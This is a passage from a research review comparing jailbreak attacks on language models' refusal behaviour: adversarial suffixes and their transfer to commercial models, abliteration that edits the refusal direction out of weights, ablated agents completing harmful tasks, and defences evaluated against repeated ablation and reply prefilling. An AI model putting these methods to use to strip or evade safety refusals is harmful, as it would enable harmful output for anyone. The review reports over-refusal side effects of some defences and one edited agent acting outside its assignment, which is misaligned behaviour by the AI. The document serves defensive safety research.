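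The experiment measured nothing inside the models and didn't attack the refusal signal, so it can't support conclusions about attacks on internal representations. Its search method, a faster relative of GCG, tries to make the model begin its reply with chosen words. The discussion nevertheless presents the 34% result on the 4-billion-parameter model as evidence about attacks on internal representations.

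The compute budget is another problem, because searching for text that works on a larger model may take more computation, and Cakar and colleagues say they lacked the resources for longer runs. They are more careful in their abstract, where they limit the finding to "compute-constrained settings". They also note that Gemma 3's very large vocabulary makes the search harder, but the vocabulary is the same at every model size, so it can't explain the decline.

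Phrase matching errs mainly by counting too many successes, so the 58% and 34% may include many replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. There is also no figure for the models without an attack to compare them with. The zero is more trustworthy, because an error in that direction is unlikely to produce it, and the attack as tested almost certainly failed.

Other results give little reason to expect size alone to protect a model. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, ablation worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters. In Winninger and colleagues' tests, the probe-guided attack had a success rate of 88% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 80% on the 3-billion one, but the difference is too small and the models too few to suggest a trend. A fair test would use the same attack on several sizes of model from one family, increase the search budget until the success rate stopped rising,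 and have people check a sample of the replies.

### Transfer to other models

Making these attacks requires white-box access, so they directly threaten only open-weight models. They can also threaten closed models if text made on one model works on another, which is called transfer.

Attacks have transferred poorly between small open models. Winninger and colleagues tried their attacks on all 12 source-target pairs among their four models. Six pairs had a success rate of zero, and the highest rate was 33%, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 1.5B. They attribute the poor transfer to how closely each attack is fitted to one model.

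Akar found much the same with a single text meant to work on many requests. On 22 requests, text made on Gemma 2 2B produced no harmful answers from the larger Gemma 2 9B, and text made on Qwen3 1.7B succeeded 9% of the time on Qwen3 4B. Akar's four main models had success rates of 4.5% to 13.6% without any attack, so the 9% may reflect no effect. On a second set of 20 requests, the transfer rates were 10% and 25% respectively. Texts made to produce German replies transferred far better, with a rate of 60% on Qwen3 4B, for example, so the poor transfer seems specific to refusal.

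In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why transfer is so uneven, using 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of two models and a smaller set for two others. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was made for but succeed on others. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

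Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other, and the refusal direction was a better one. Requests whose activations pointed less strongly along that direction were easier to attack, and suffixes that pushed activations further against it tended to succeed more widely. Suffixes that caused large shifts perpendicular to the direction also tended to do so, which suggests that successful suffixes do more than lower the refusal signal.

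Angell and colleagues tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests in 20 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Success on one model better predicted success on another when the two models represented ordinary, harmless prompts in similar ways. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Most of these jailbreaks were not based on the refusal direction, so the finding is about jailbreaks in general.

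Against this background, the rates that Huang and colleagues reported for commercial models in 2025 stand out. They made 50 suffixes on Llama 3 8B with a search that included the refusal signal, picked the one that did best on a first set of requests, and sent it unchanged to other companies' models with new requests. They also tried counting a request as broken if any of the 50 suffixes worked:

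| Target model | One suffix, 50 AdvBench requests (Llama Guard 2) | One suffix, 200 HarmBench requests (HarmBench classifier) | Any of 50 suffixes, same HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 56% | 83% |
| o1-mini | 54% | 43% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 26% | 58% |

For every model, a single suffix succeeded less often on HarmBench requests than on AdvBench requests. The two tests also used different judges, so it isn't clear whether the requests or the judges caused the difference. Huang and colleagues think their rates are, if anything, too low, because automated judges often missed harmful replies in foreign languages or in code. Their judges did at least check for harmful content rather than for the absence of a refusal.

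The refusal signal accounts for only part of these success rates. The attack in the table, whose figures are quoted most often, started from a prompt that a person had written. On GPT-4o, the same handwritten start succeeded on 56% of the AdvBench requests without the refusal signal and 76% with it, a difference of ten requests out of 50. The signal also helped the fully automatic version, which started from random text and reached 22%, compared with 2% for plain GCG.

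The handwritten start may also explain why these suffixes transferred so much better than those tested between small models. Readable text that persuades one model can plausibly persuade another, while text fitted to one model's activations is less likely to. It probably also helped that Huang and colleagues transferred only the best of 50 suffixes. Even so, transfer was not universal. The automatic version, which used a separate suffix for each request, succeeded on 82 to 90% of requests with Vicuna and Mistral models but on only 8% with Llama 2.

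These figures are out of date because all the commercial models in the table have been replaced. A suffix's success on GPT-4o in 2025 is weak evidence that it would work on current systems, which have had different safety training and may have additional filters. Huang and colleagues found that some prompts sent to o1 were rejected before they reached the model, probably by an input filter.

The success rates given here for text attacks on the refusal signal all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, the newest being Qwen3. Young's November 2026 study covers recent open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, but it tests weight edits rather than text attacks. How often text attacks would work on current models, open or closed, is therefore unknown, and neither the 91% nor the 1% is a sound basis for guessing.

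## Removing the direction from the model, compared with changing the input

Someone with a model's weights can remove the refusal direction from the model itself and then send harmful requests in plain language, without searching for words that lower the refusal signal. Researchers have measured the effect of this removal much more often than they have compared it directly with adversarial text, and many of the available figures come from different models, judges or budgets.

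### A temporary change and a permanent one

Directional ablation can take place while a model runs, in which case the model returns to normal when the intervention stops. Abliteration makes the change permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model adds anything along the direction. The residual stream is the sum of what each part adds, so it then has no component along that direction.

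Arditi and colleagues show that the two forms are mathematically equivalent in the models they tested, so their results for one also hold for the other. But Young notes that the usual weight edit is incomplete in the Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and recent OLMo models, because a rescaling step lets part of the direction back into the residual stream.

An edited model is an ordinary set of weights, so it runs on standard software, and anyone who receives a copy gets the change without having to understand it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing for a model with 70 billion parameters would cost less than $5. Their edit needs examples of harmful requests but no harmful answers, whereas fine-tuning a model to comply needs both.

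Many edited models are available online. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), which tests security agents, points out that studies of the technique do not validate every model marketed as abliterated. Some of these models may still refuse requests or differ from the original models in other ways.

### The HarmBench comparison

The best-known comparison with other attacks is also by Arditi and colleagues. They gave their edited models the 159 harmful requests in HarmBench's standard test set, scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier, and listed the results next to those for several input attacks:

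| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 7.0% |
| Direction removed, default system prompt | 22.6% | 79.2% |
| Direction removed, no system prompt | 79.9% | 74.8% |
| GCG suffix shared across requests | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Separate GCG suffix for each request | 34.5% | 79.5% |

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt. Leaving it out raised the success rate by 57 percentage points on Llama 2 7B, and from 7% and 4% to more than 60% on the two larger Llama 2 models. On the three Qwen models, leaving it out moved the success rate up or down by less than 10 points.

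Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Arditi and colleagues concluded from further tests that this does not fully explain the difference, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general. Llama 2 could still decline most harmful requests after its refusal direction was removed, as long as a system prompt was present. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues told models to refuse everything, removing the safety directions did little to stop the refusals.

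Anyone who can edit Llama 2's weights can also delete the system prompt, so 79.9% is the realistic success rate for abliteration. Someone sending a suffix to a hosted model can't remove the provider's system prompt. The 79.9% isn't comparable with the 34.5% for separate suffixes, because the 34.5% was measured with the system prompt and the 79.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues give no suffix results without the system prompt.

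The 22.6% and 34.5% figures use the same system prompt, but the 22.6% comes from a single edit applied to every request, while the 34.5% comes from a new search for each request. The closest match to the edit is the suffix shared across requests, at 20.0%. The difference between 22.6% and 20.0% is about four requests out of 159, which is too small to mean much.

The requests may also differ slightly. Out of 159 requests, 36 successes give 22.6% and 126 give 79.2%, but no whole number of successes gives 34.5% or 79.5%, so the suffix figures probably come from a different set of requests or from an average over several runs. This would hardly affect a gap of 57 points, but it is another reason to ignore the difference between Qwen's 79.2% and 79.5%.

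### What else the edit changes

A model that stops refusing is less useful to an attacker if it also becomes less capable. Arditi and colleagues ran each model through standard tests before and after the edit. MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects, ARC covers school science, GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. These are the changes in percentage points for the largest model in each family:

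| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most of these changes are within the margin of error. On the first three tests, some scores rose and others fell, as you would expect from random variation. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, which is harder to attribute to chance than a drop of one or two points in a single model.

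Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because TruthfulQA comes close to topics that models refuse. Its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. A model may rely partly on the refusal signal when it declines to endorse a conspiracy theory. Earlier researchers who removed refusal by fine-tuning saw the same drop, so losing refusal probably causes it, whatever the technique.

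Later work found that the edit can do more damage than this. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared publicly available abliteration programs on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the programs and three of the models had complete before-and-after test scores, giving nine combinations. GSM8K scores changed by less than 2 points in seven of them, fell by 4.5 points in another, and fell by 18.8 points in the last, from 71% to 52%.

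The largest loss, 18.8 points, and the largest gain, 1.5 points, both occurred in Yi 1.5 9B, with different programs. So removing refusal from that model doesn't have to cause such a loss. Each result comes from a single run, but the standard error on this test is about 1.3 points, so chance variation in the test questions can't explain the 18.8-point loss.

In the same study, models that kept more of their refusals after editing also tended to change more in how they began their replies to harmless prompts. The correlation was 0.87, though across only eight models. If it holds more widely, the edit may do more damage to models in which it removes fewer refusals.

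Standard tests can miss other changes. Young cites work in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never led to refusals. In Young's own November 2026 experiments, 41 of 42 edited models refused significantly fewer harmless requests than they did before editing. Many users would welcome this change, and it may be why some people download these models.

CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes abliteration of the very largest models as uncertain and says it often degrades performance. Most published tests use much smaller models. But size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Young cites a survey of 24 open models in which vulnerability depended on the particular model, not its size.

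### Are newer models harder to edit?

Model developers have had more than two years to respond to the 2024 findings. The creator of one abliteration technique reported in 2026 that removing a refusal direction increasingly fails on new models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family.

Young edited every model with several techniques, using the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how much the edit could change the model's first output token on harmless prompts. Young then used the WildGuard classifier to count refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing. If newer models resist editing better, they should keep more of their refusals than their predecessors.

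For techniques that remove one or more refusal directions, the average results were:

| Pair | Newer minus older, before editing | Newer minus older, after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13 points | +11 points |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1 | +5 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +1 | +37 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +18 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16 | +17 |

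Only the OLMo pair shows a large increase in resistance to editing. Its newer model refused much more often than the older one after editing, but not before. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more often after editing, but by about the same margin as before. The newer Mistral model's refusal rate was 18 points higher than the older model's before editing, but no higher afterward.

Young also tried a technique that doesn't assume refusal lies along particular directions. With it, the newer models refused from 26 points less to 34 points more than their predecessors, and the pattern across the families was different. So a newer model can look resistant to one kind of edit and vulnerable to another.

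The choice of prompts also mattered. The 5-point increase in the Gemma pair combines a 49-point rise on 200 requests for malicious code with a 7-point fall on the other 772 prompts. An evaluator who used only one of these sets would have reached a confident but misleading conclusion about whether the newer Gemma was harder to edit.

Repeating the edit can also change the result. The search for a good edit involves random choices, so Young ran it a second time on the smallest pair of models. The refusal rate of the edited models changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. For the technique that doesn't rely on directions, a 14-point difference between the old and new model disappeared in the second run. Young edited each of the larger models only once per technique, and only the OLMo increase stood out from this variation under both statistical models used to estimate it.

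All these figures depend on how much effort went into the edits. Other people had already published edited versions of some of the same models. For two of the newer models, the public version refused about 1% of the prompts, compared with 11% and 14% for Young's most compliant versions, and its overall capability changed by less than a point. Young's refusal rates are therefore an upper limit on what would remain after a more determined attempt. Young also switched off the models' written reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

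### When the model can act

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. Refusing in conversation and refusing to act are different behaviours, so a model could lose one and keep the other. An agent also needs to stay competent over many steps, so minor damage from removing the direction might matter more.

In an early test described in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 70B and gave the model simple tools. They found that it could complete harmful tasks such as bribing officials and crafting phishing attacks.

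*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich et al., December 2026) extended the test to four families of open-weight models with different architectures, using AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. The unaltered models refused between 29% and 85% of the tasks, and the altered ones refused 0 to 3%. Harmful task completion reached 73% in the altered version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The altered models largely kept their general knowledge, tool-calling accuracy and knowledge of hazardous procedures.

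The fall in refusal overstates the increase in harm. The highest completion rate in the study was 73%, even with almost no refusals left, so some tasks must have failed for lack of ability. A model that originally refused only 29% of the tasks was already attempting most of them, so removing refusal can't have changed its behaviour as much as it did in a model that refused 85%.

Three of the four families also stayed as resistant as before to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. In those families, this resistance seems to depend on something other than the refusal direction. This would benefit an attacker who wants an agent to carry out harmful requests, because the agent would be no easier for others to hijack.

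Counting refusals is a poor way to measure agents, because a model can express reluctance and still carry out the action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) therefore checks the tool calls directly, so no judge has to interpret the model's wording. For 200 harmful prompts, it records how often the model called any tool and how many of those calls were unsafe, before and after ablation. These two measures distinguish an edit that makes the model choose harmful actions from one that only makes it use tools more often.

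Removing refusal doesn't reliably make an agent better at legitimate security work, although people often give that as a reason for doing it. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested four standard models and their uncensored or abliterated versions on 30 tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities in software they had permission to examine. According to *Abliterated, but Better?*, some model families improved greatly, others got worse, and in some examples the models had not refused at all. In those cases, any difference must come from side effects of the modification or from chance. Some of the modified models may also have had other training, so the results don't isolate the effect of removing a direction.

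Young cites a starker result from another security study. Removing a single direction raised the model's task score only from 0.46 to 0.50, but raised unsafe compliance, its tendency to do things outside its assignment, from 0.10 to 0.47.

### What each approach asks of an attacker

The main practical differences between the two families of attack follow from where the change takes place:

| | Removing the direction | Adversarial text |
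|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights, or the ability to change activations | Usually weights to create the text, but only a way to send messages to use it |
| Effort per request | None after the edit | A new search, or reuse of text meant to work on many requests |
| Persistence | Permanent in the edited copy and any copies of it | Only while the text is in the conversation |
| Reach to closed models | None, unless the weights leak or the provider allows such changes | Possible through transfer, with very uneven success |
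| Side effects | Can affect every reply | Affects only replies to prompts that contain the text |

Abliteration requires access to the weights, so its success rate doesn't directly measure the risk from a model whose weights stay on the provider's machines. If a model's weights are public, attackers can still edit them even when a defence stops adversarial text.

Handwritten attacks need neither access to the model's weights nor an automated search. A person who finds a role-play scenario that works can reuse it, so the effort in the table's second column applies mainly to text that a program has to find.

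The quality of the harmful answers is harder to compare. Adversarial text added to a request can change how the model interprets it, as in the cake recipes that Llama produced when asked about bombs. Abliteration avoids this problem because it leaves the request unchanged. Arditi and colleagues similarly argue that jailbreak prompts can significantly reduce a model's performance, while their edit mostly preserves it.

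The limited direct evidence is consistent with this. In Cakar and colleagues' tests, HarmBench's classifier counted far more harmful replies after ablation than with suffixes. In Akar's tests, it counted about twice as many with an added vector as with text that imitated the vector. Akar's vector pushed the model away from refusing and didn't remove a direction, so that result is evidence about changing activations in general.

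Even so, many replies from edited models are harmless. In Young's November 2026 study, HarmBench's classifier rated 75% of non-refusals as harmful. The other quarter could include warnings, answers to a milder version of the request, and failed attempts. Removing refusal gives an attacker access only to what the model can already do. Young cites work on edited coding models that agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

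### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison of suffixes and ablation would use the same model, requests, system prompt and judge, and give each attack a reasonable budget. No published comparison quite meets this standard. Cakar and colleagues scored both attacks on the same model with the same judges, but their suffix search was short, so their results probably understate what suffixes can do. Arditi and colleagues included a separate suffix search for each request, but tested suffixes only with the system prompt.

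Comparisons across studies are much weaker evidence. Winninger and colleagues' success rates of 80 to 91% for adversarial text are higher than the 22.6% for ablation on Llama 2 7B, but these figures can't show which method works better. The adversarial-text results come from newer, smaller models, an easier set of requests and a different judge, and the 22.6% depends on a system prompt that an attacker could delete.

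Phrase matching may make opposite errors for the two kinds of attack. With suffixes, it counts many useless replies as successes. With edited models, it can count answers as refusals, because the replies often still include phrases such as "this is illegal" while answering the question. In the 2025 comparison, Young scored 900 replies from edited models. Phrase matching counted 72% as answered, while a trained classifier counted 96%.

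The November 2026 study found a smaller gap in the same direction, about 8 points relative to WildGuard, but only when phrase matching covered the whole reply. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so it isn't certain which method was right. But comparing suffixes with ablation by phrase matching alone could easily make the suffixes look too strong and ablation too weak.

Refusal rates and attack success rates aren't interchangeable, so comparing the agent results with a HarmBench success rate would require completion rates for both the altered and unaltered models.

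### Could any text have the same effect?

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (April 2026), Mishra, Khashabi and Liu proved that adding a vector to a model's activations almost certainly produces a state that no prompt can produce. They argued that even if removing the refusal direction makes a model comply, it doesn't follow that a prompt could do the same.

Text is made of separate tokens, and a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt gives one activation at any chosen place in the network. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and no prompt can produce the activations between them.

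Adding a vector moves an activation away from the point that the prompt produced. Mishra and colleagues prove that there is zero probability that it lands exactly on a point another prompt could produce, both for random vectors and for the difference in means that researchers use to steer refusal. The probability is over the random weights a model has before training, and the proof relies on an earlier result that ordinary training preserves this property.

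Someone could deliberately choose a vector that makes the activation match another prompt's, but Mishra and colleagues show that the match would almost certainly break at the next token. They also searched for matching text in three open models. They tried to work backwards from the altered activations to a prompt and found none that fitted. They also put many examples of the desired behaviour before the request, and the activations still didn't match.

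The proof is correct, but an attacker doesn't need to match the activations exactly. The earlier result behind the proof says that any two different prompts almost certainly produce different activations. Adding a single space to a request therefore produces activations that the original request could never produce, yet the model will usually give much the same reply. Different activations can lead to the same behavior, whether the model refuses or complies.

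Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 2, and a researcher's intervention lowers the signal from 6 to 0.5. Text that lowers it to 0.7 and changes several unrelated activation values has not reproduced the researcher's state, but the model still answers because the signal is below 2. Whether an attack works depends on how close text can get to the altered activation and how close it needs to get, which the proof doesn't establish.

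In Akar's experiments, the text that imitated the German vector only approximated its effect on the activations, but it produced German replies almost as often as the vector did. The same approach was less successful at producing harmful answers, so how well text can imitate an internal change seems to depend on the behaviour.

The proof covers added vectors, but abliteration removes a component. A similar result probably holds for removal. Removal sets the projection onto the refusal direction to exactly zero, and ordinary text would do that only by coincidence. That result would have the same weakness, since text that produced a projection of 0.01 might work just as well.

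But Mishra and colleagues' practical conclusion doesn't depend on exact matching. Switching off refusal inside the model doesn't show that any text could do the same, or that anyone could find such text. A failed search for text also doesn't show that the model is resistant, because the search method may have been too weak, as the very different suffix results on Llama 2 suggest.

Internal attacks can still help to predict how well a model will withstand input attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared five input attacks with six that altered a model's weights or activations. In one experiment, the researchers used eight methods to train versions of Llama 3 8B to forget hazardous biology, then tried to restore the knowledge.

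The original model correctly answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions on the subject. After the training, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, which is close to guessing. The most effective input attack raised these scores to between 27% and 39%, and the most effective internal attack raised them to between 36% and 71%. The internal attack raised the score more in all eight cases.

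Models that were more vulnerable to several of the internal attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks. Che and colleagues conclude that internal attacks can give a cautious estimate of how well unfamiliar input attacks might work. A model that withstands changes to its weights will probably withstand hostile text too.

None of the six internal attacks removed a refusal direction, and recovering facts for a multiple-choice test is different from getting a model to comply with a request. Ablation may also be a less informative test, because it stops many refusals in most of the open models researchers have tried and so may not separate robust models from vulnerable ones. The amount of refusal that remains after ablation might be more useful, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts how well a model resists adversarial text.

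## Defences and how well they hold

Some defences train a model to keep refusing when its refusal signal falls, some mislead people who try to locate the signal, and others monitor the model for signs of an attack. Many do well against the attacks their developers chose, but few have been tested against an attacker who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. Without that test, a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were made for a different model.

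### Training under ablation

A developer who expects attackers to remove the refusal direction can remove it during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. At each training step, they estimate the direction from a new sample of harmful and harmless requests, ablate it on the harmful ones, and adjust the weights to make a refusal more likely. They ablate the direction by setting the activations' projection onto it to the average for harmless requests, because setting it to zero had degraded the model in early experiments.

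Yu and colleagues wanted this defence to protect against adversarial text too. Training a model on such text usually requires searching for new examples as the model changes, and a single example can take thousands of model evaluations. Ablation can replace that search, using less compute, if input attacks work by lowering the refusal signal. In three models, four kinds of input attack all shifted activations against the refusal direction, and the attacks largely stopped working when the researchers restored the signal to its usual level for harmful requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that restoring the signal in one Gemma 2 9B model cut an input attack's success rate from 82% to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size, as a control, left it at 80%.

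Young reports that Yu and colleagues' training lowered the success of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, later found that ablation succeeded on 4% of requests in a Llama 3 8B model trained this way, compared with 85% in the original. But an automated program that edits the weights still succeeded on 85%, and GCG suffixes succeeded slightly more often against the trained model (31%) than against the original (28%).

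The trained model also answered only 60% of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, while the original answered 95%. Some of the trained model's resistance may therefore come from refusing more requests in general.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which ablates the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal after the direction is removed. Some training examples also begin the reply with part of a harmful answer and teach the model to switch to a refusal. The paper reports that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, with little loss of capability.

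*Fail-Closed Alignment* retested DeepRefusal on five models. Six input attacks succeeded on an average of 3% of requests, compared with 28% for the undefended models. Ablation succeeded more often in Llama 3 8B, with a rate of 16% when the difference in means was removed and 37.5% when a direction found by Wollschläger and colleagues' method was removed. Both rates were above 90% without the defence. DeepRefusal's training removes only the difference in means, and the model seems to have learned to refuse without that estimate of the refusal direction better than without the other.

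DeepRefusal also increased needless refusals. After the training, Gemma 2 2B answered 34% of harmless requests that sound harmful, down from 98%. The test used only 50 requests, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

### Spreading refusal over independent signals

DeepRefusal removes the same direction throughout training, so training could shift refusal to another direction that is just as easy to remove. *Fail-Closed Alignment*, from February 2026, tries to prevent this by training in rounds. In each round, the researchers find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction on the list removed at once. On harmless requests, they remove nothing and train the model to stay close to its original predictions.

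These are the results after up to ten rounds, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge:

| Model | Success of six input attacks (average) | Success of ablation (average of two directions) | Harmless but harmful-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% → 1% | 65% → 1% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% → 0.5% | 93% → 9% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41% → 1% | 92% → 1% | 98% → 88% |
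| Gemma 2 9B | 48% → 5% | 52% → 0% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29% → 1% | – | 94% → 96% |

Average accuracy on six general tests fell by less than a point in every model. The main drawback was an increase in refusals of harmless requests (last column), which varied a lot between models. Llama 2, already the most cautious model, afterwards refused more than half of these requests.

Three of the six input attacks searched for new text against each defended model. This is a harder test than reusing text made for the original model, though the attacks were not tailored to how the defence works.

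The best evidence that the training creates redundancy comes from Llama 3 8B. Removing all ten directions found during training raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. The researchers also trained a comparison model in which each round removed only the newest direction. This model acquired several refusal directions too, but it still needed them to work together, and removing all ten raised the attack success rate to 97%.

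Only the first five of the ten directions were active on harmful requests, while the last five barely responded to any prompt. The researchers suspect that the later rounds produced a form of refusal that single directions don't capture. If so, removing the ten directions doesn't test that part of the mechanism, and a different attack might still disable it. The published tests did not include an attacker who repeatedly measures and removes directions in the finished model.

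The defence was also much weaker when the attacker wrote the start of the reply, which anyone running their own copy of a model can do. This attack succeeded 50% of the time across the five models before training and 22% afterwards, but it still succeeded 84 to 88% of the time on Llama 3 8B.

Another defence, cited by Young, trains models to give longer refusals, so that the refusal signal spreads over more tokens. Abliteration lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in ordinary models.

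Structured redundancy may not be necessary to defend well against text attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment* also tested latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the activations and trains the model to resist them. The six input attacks had an average success rate of 2.1% against this method, compared with 1.6% against fail-closed training, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, latent adversarial training used over five times as much computation per training step and led to more needless refusals.

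### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

Chua and colleagues designed HARC around their finding that some attacks lower the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal high, and others do the reverse. If both signals rose together on every harmful request, an attacker would have to suppress both.

HARC measures how closely activations align with each direction and adds a penalty when either alignment is too low:

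penalty on a harmful request = max(0, target − harmfulness) + max(0, target − refusal)

Suppose the target is 0.5, and a harmful request has a harmfulness alignment of 0.6 and a refusal alignment of 0.1. The harmfulness term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises the refusal alignment. On harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive alignment, which discourages needless refusals. A similar penalty applies to the start of the reply, because the model may detect harm only once it begins to answer. Other parts of the training teach the model to refuse explicitly and keep its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

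"Coupling" is slightly too strong a word for this, because the formula raises each signal separately and nothing in it makes one trigger the other. Only testing can show whether the two signals rise together on an unfamiliar attack.

Chua and colleagues tested four input attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 47% → 6% | 75% → 14% |
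| Persuasion | 66% → 1% | 73% → 4% |
| Nested fiction | 25% → 1% | 64% → 1% |
| Disguise as code | 35% → 29% | 42% → 34% |

General capability did not fall in either model. On one test of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals fell from 11% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9% to 3% in Qwen. On a second test, refusals fell in Qwen and rose by less than one percentage point in Llama. Few defences both improve robustness and reduce needless refusals.

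The defence had little effect on code disguises, which fits Chua and colleagues' earlier finding that these prompts suppress both signals, leaving the training little to strengthen. It worked better in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where the success rate of attacks using code disguises fell from 69% to 24%.

Chua and colleagues assumed that attackers could send text but not change the model, and they don't report an ablation test. When they fine-tuned the defended model to comply, about 160 harmful examples were enough to break the defence. They suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of what the model represents, which is also why it preserves capability. They did not test an attacker who knows about HARC, and write that such tests are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment.

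### Planting decoy directions

In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues proposed a different kind of defence, which corrupts the measurement an attacker needs to find the refusal mechanism but leaves the mechanism itself unchanged.

They repurpose a few neurons that normally contribute little to the model's output. Each one reads the refusal signal and writes a much larger signal along a decoy direction, at right angles to the refusal direction. The decoy signal grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so harmful requests produce a large decoy signal and most harmless ones produce very little.

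Suppose the first number in an activation is the refusal signal and the second is the decoy. Harmful requests average (4, 40) and harmless ones average (0, 0). The difference in means is (4, 40), which points almost entirely along the decoy and has an overlap of 0.1 with the real refusal direction. Removing the difference-in-means direction therefore leaves 99% (1 − 0.1²) of a signal that lies purely along the real one.

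An activation of exactly (4, 40) would still lose both parts, so the defence presumably relies on later layers adding more refusal signal after the decoy is gone. This would fit the finding that decoys work best when placed before the layers refusal depends on, in models where those layers form a narrow range.

Muhamed and colleagues prove that the attacker's estimate overlaps only slightly with the real refusal direction if the decoy signal is large enough compared with everything else. The proof covers only an attacker who measures once. If the attacker removes the decoy and measures again, the activations are different, so the guarantee no longer applies.

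Their comparison on Llama 3 8B includes this kind of informed attacker. It also includes two other trained defences. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that lead to harmful output, and RepBend reshapes activations along learned safety directions. The success rates are averages over three judges:

| Defence | Single ablation | Automated weight editing | Repeated measurement and ablation, worst case | Harmless but harmful-sounding requests answered |
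|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 89% | – | 95% |
| Yu and colleagues' training | 4% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers | 1% | 24% | 75% | 96% |
| RepBend | 5% | 1% | 58% | 98% |
| Decoy directions | 2% | 18% | 65% | 92% |

Every defence in the table works very well against a single ablation but fails on most requests when the attacker repeatedly measures and ablates the refusal direction. For released weights, the fourth column is a better guide to how well a defence holds than the second, because nothing stops an attacker from trying again.

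The decoy row also combines two versions of the defence. The 65% comes from a version with eight groups of decoy neurons, while the other figures come from the simplest version, which has one group. Several weaker decoys protect better than one strong decoy when an attack removes several directions, but worse when it removes only one. The decoys are weaker because spreading a fixed total strength *B* evenly over *k* directions gives each a strength of *B* ÷ √*k*. For example, a total strength of 40 can go into one direction, or into four directions at 20 each.

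Muhamed and colleagues also tried to locate and disable the decoy neurons in their own defended models. This restored only part of the attack's success, apparently because the corrupted measurement hides the neurons as well as the direction. They tried only a few such methods, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

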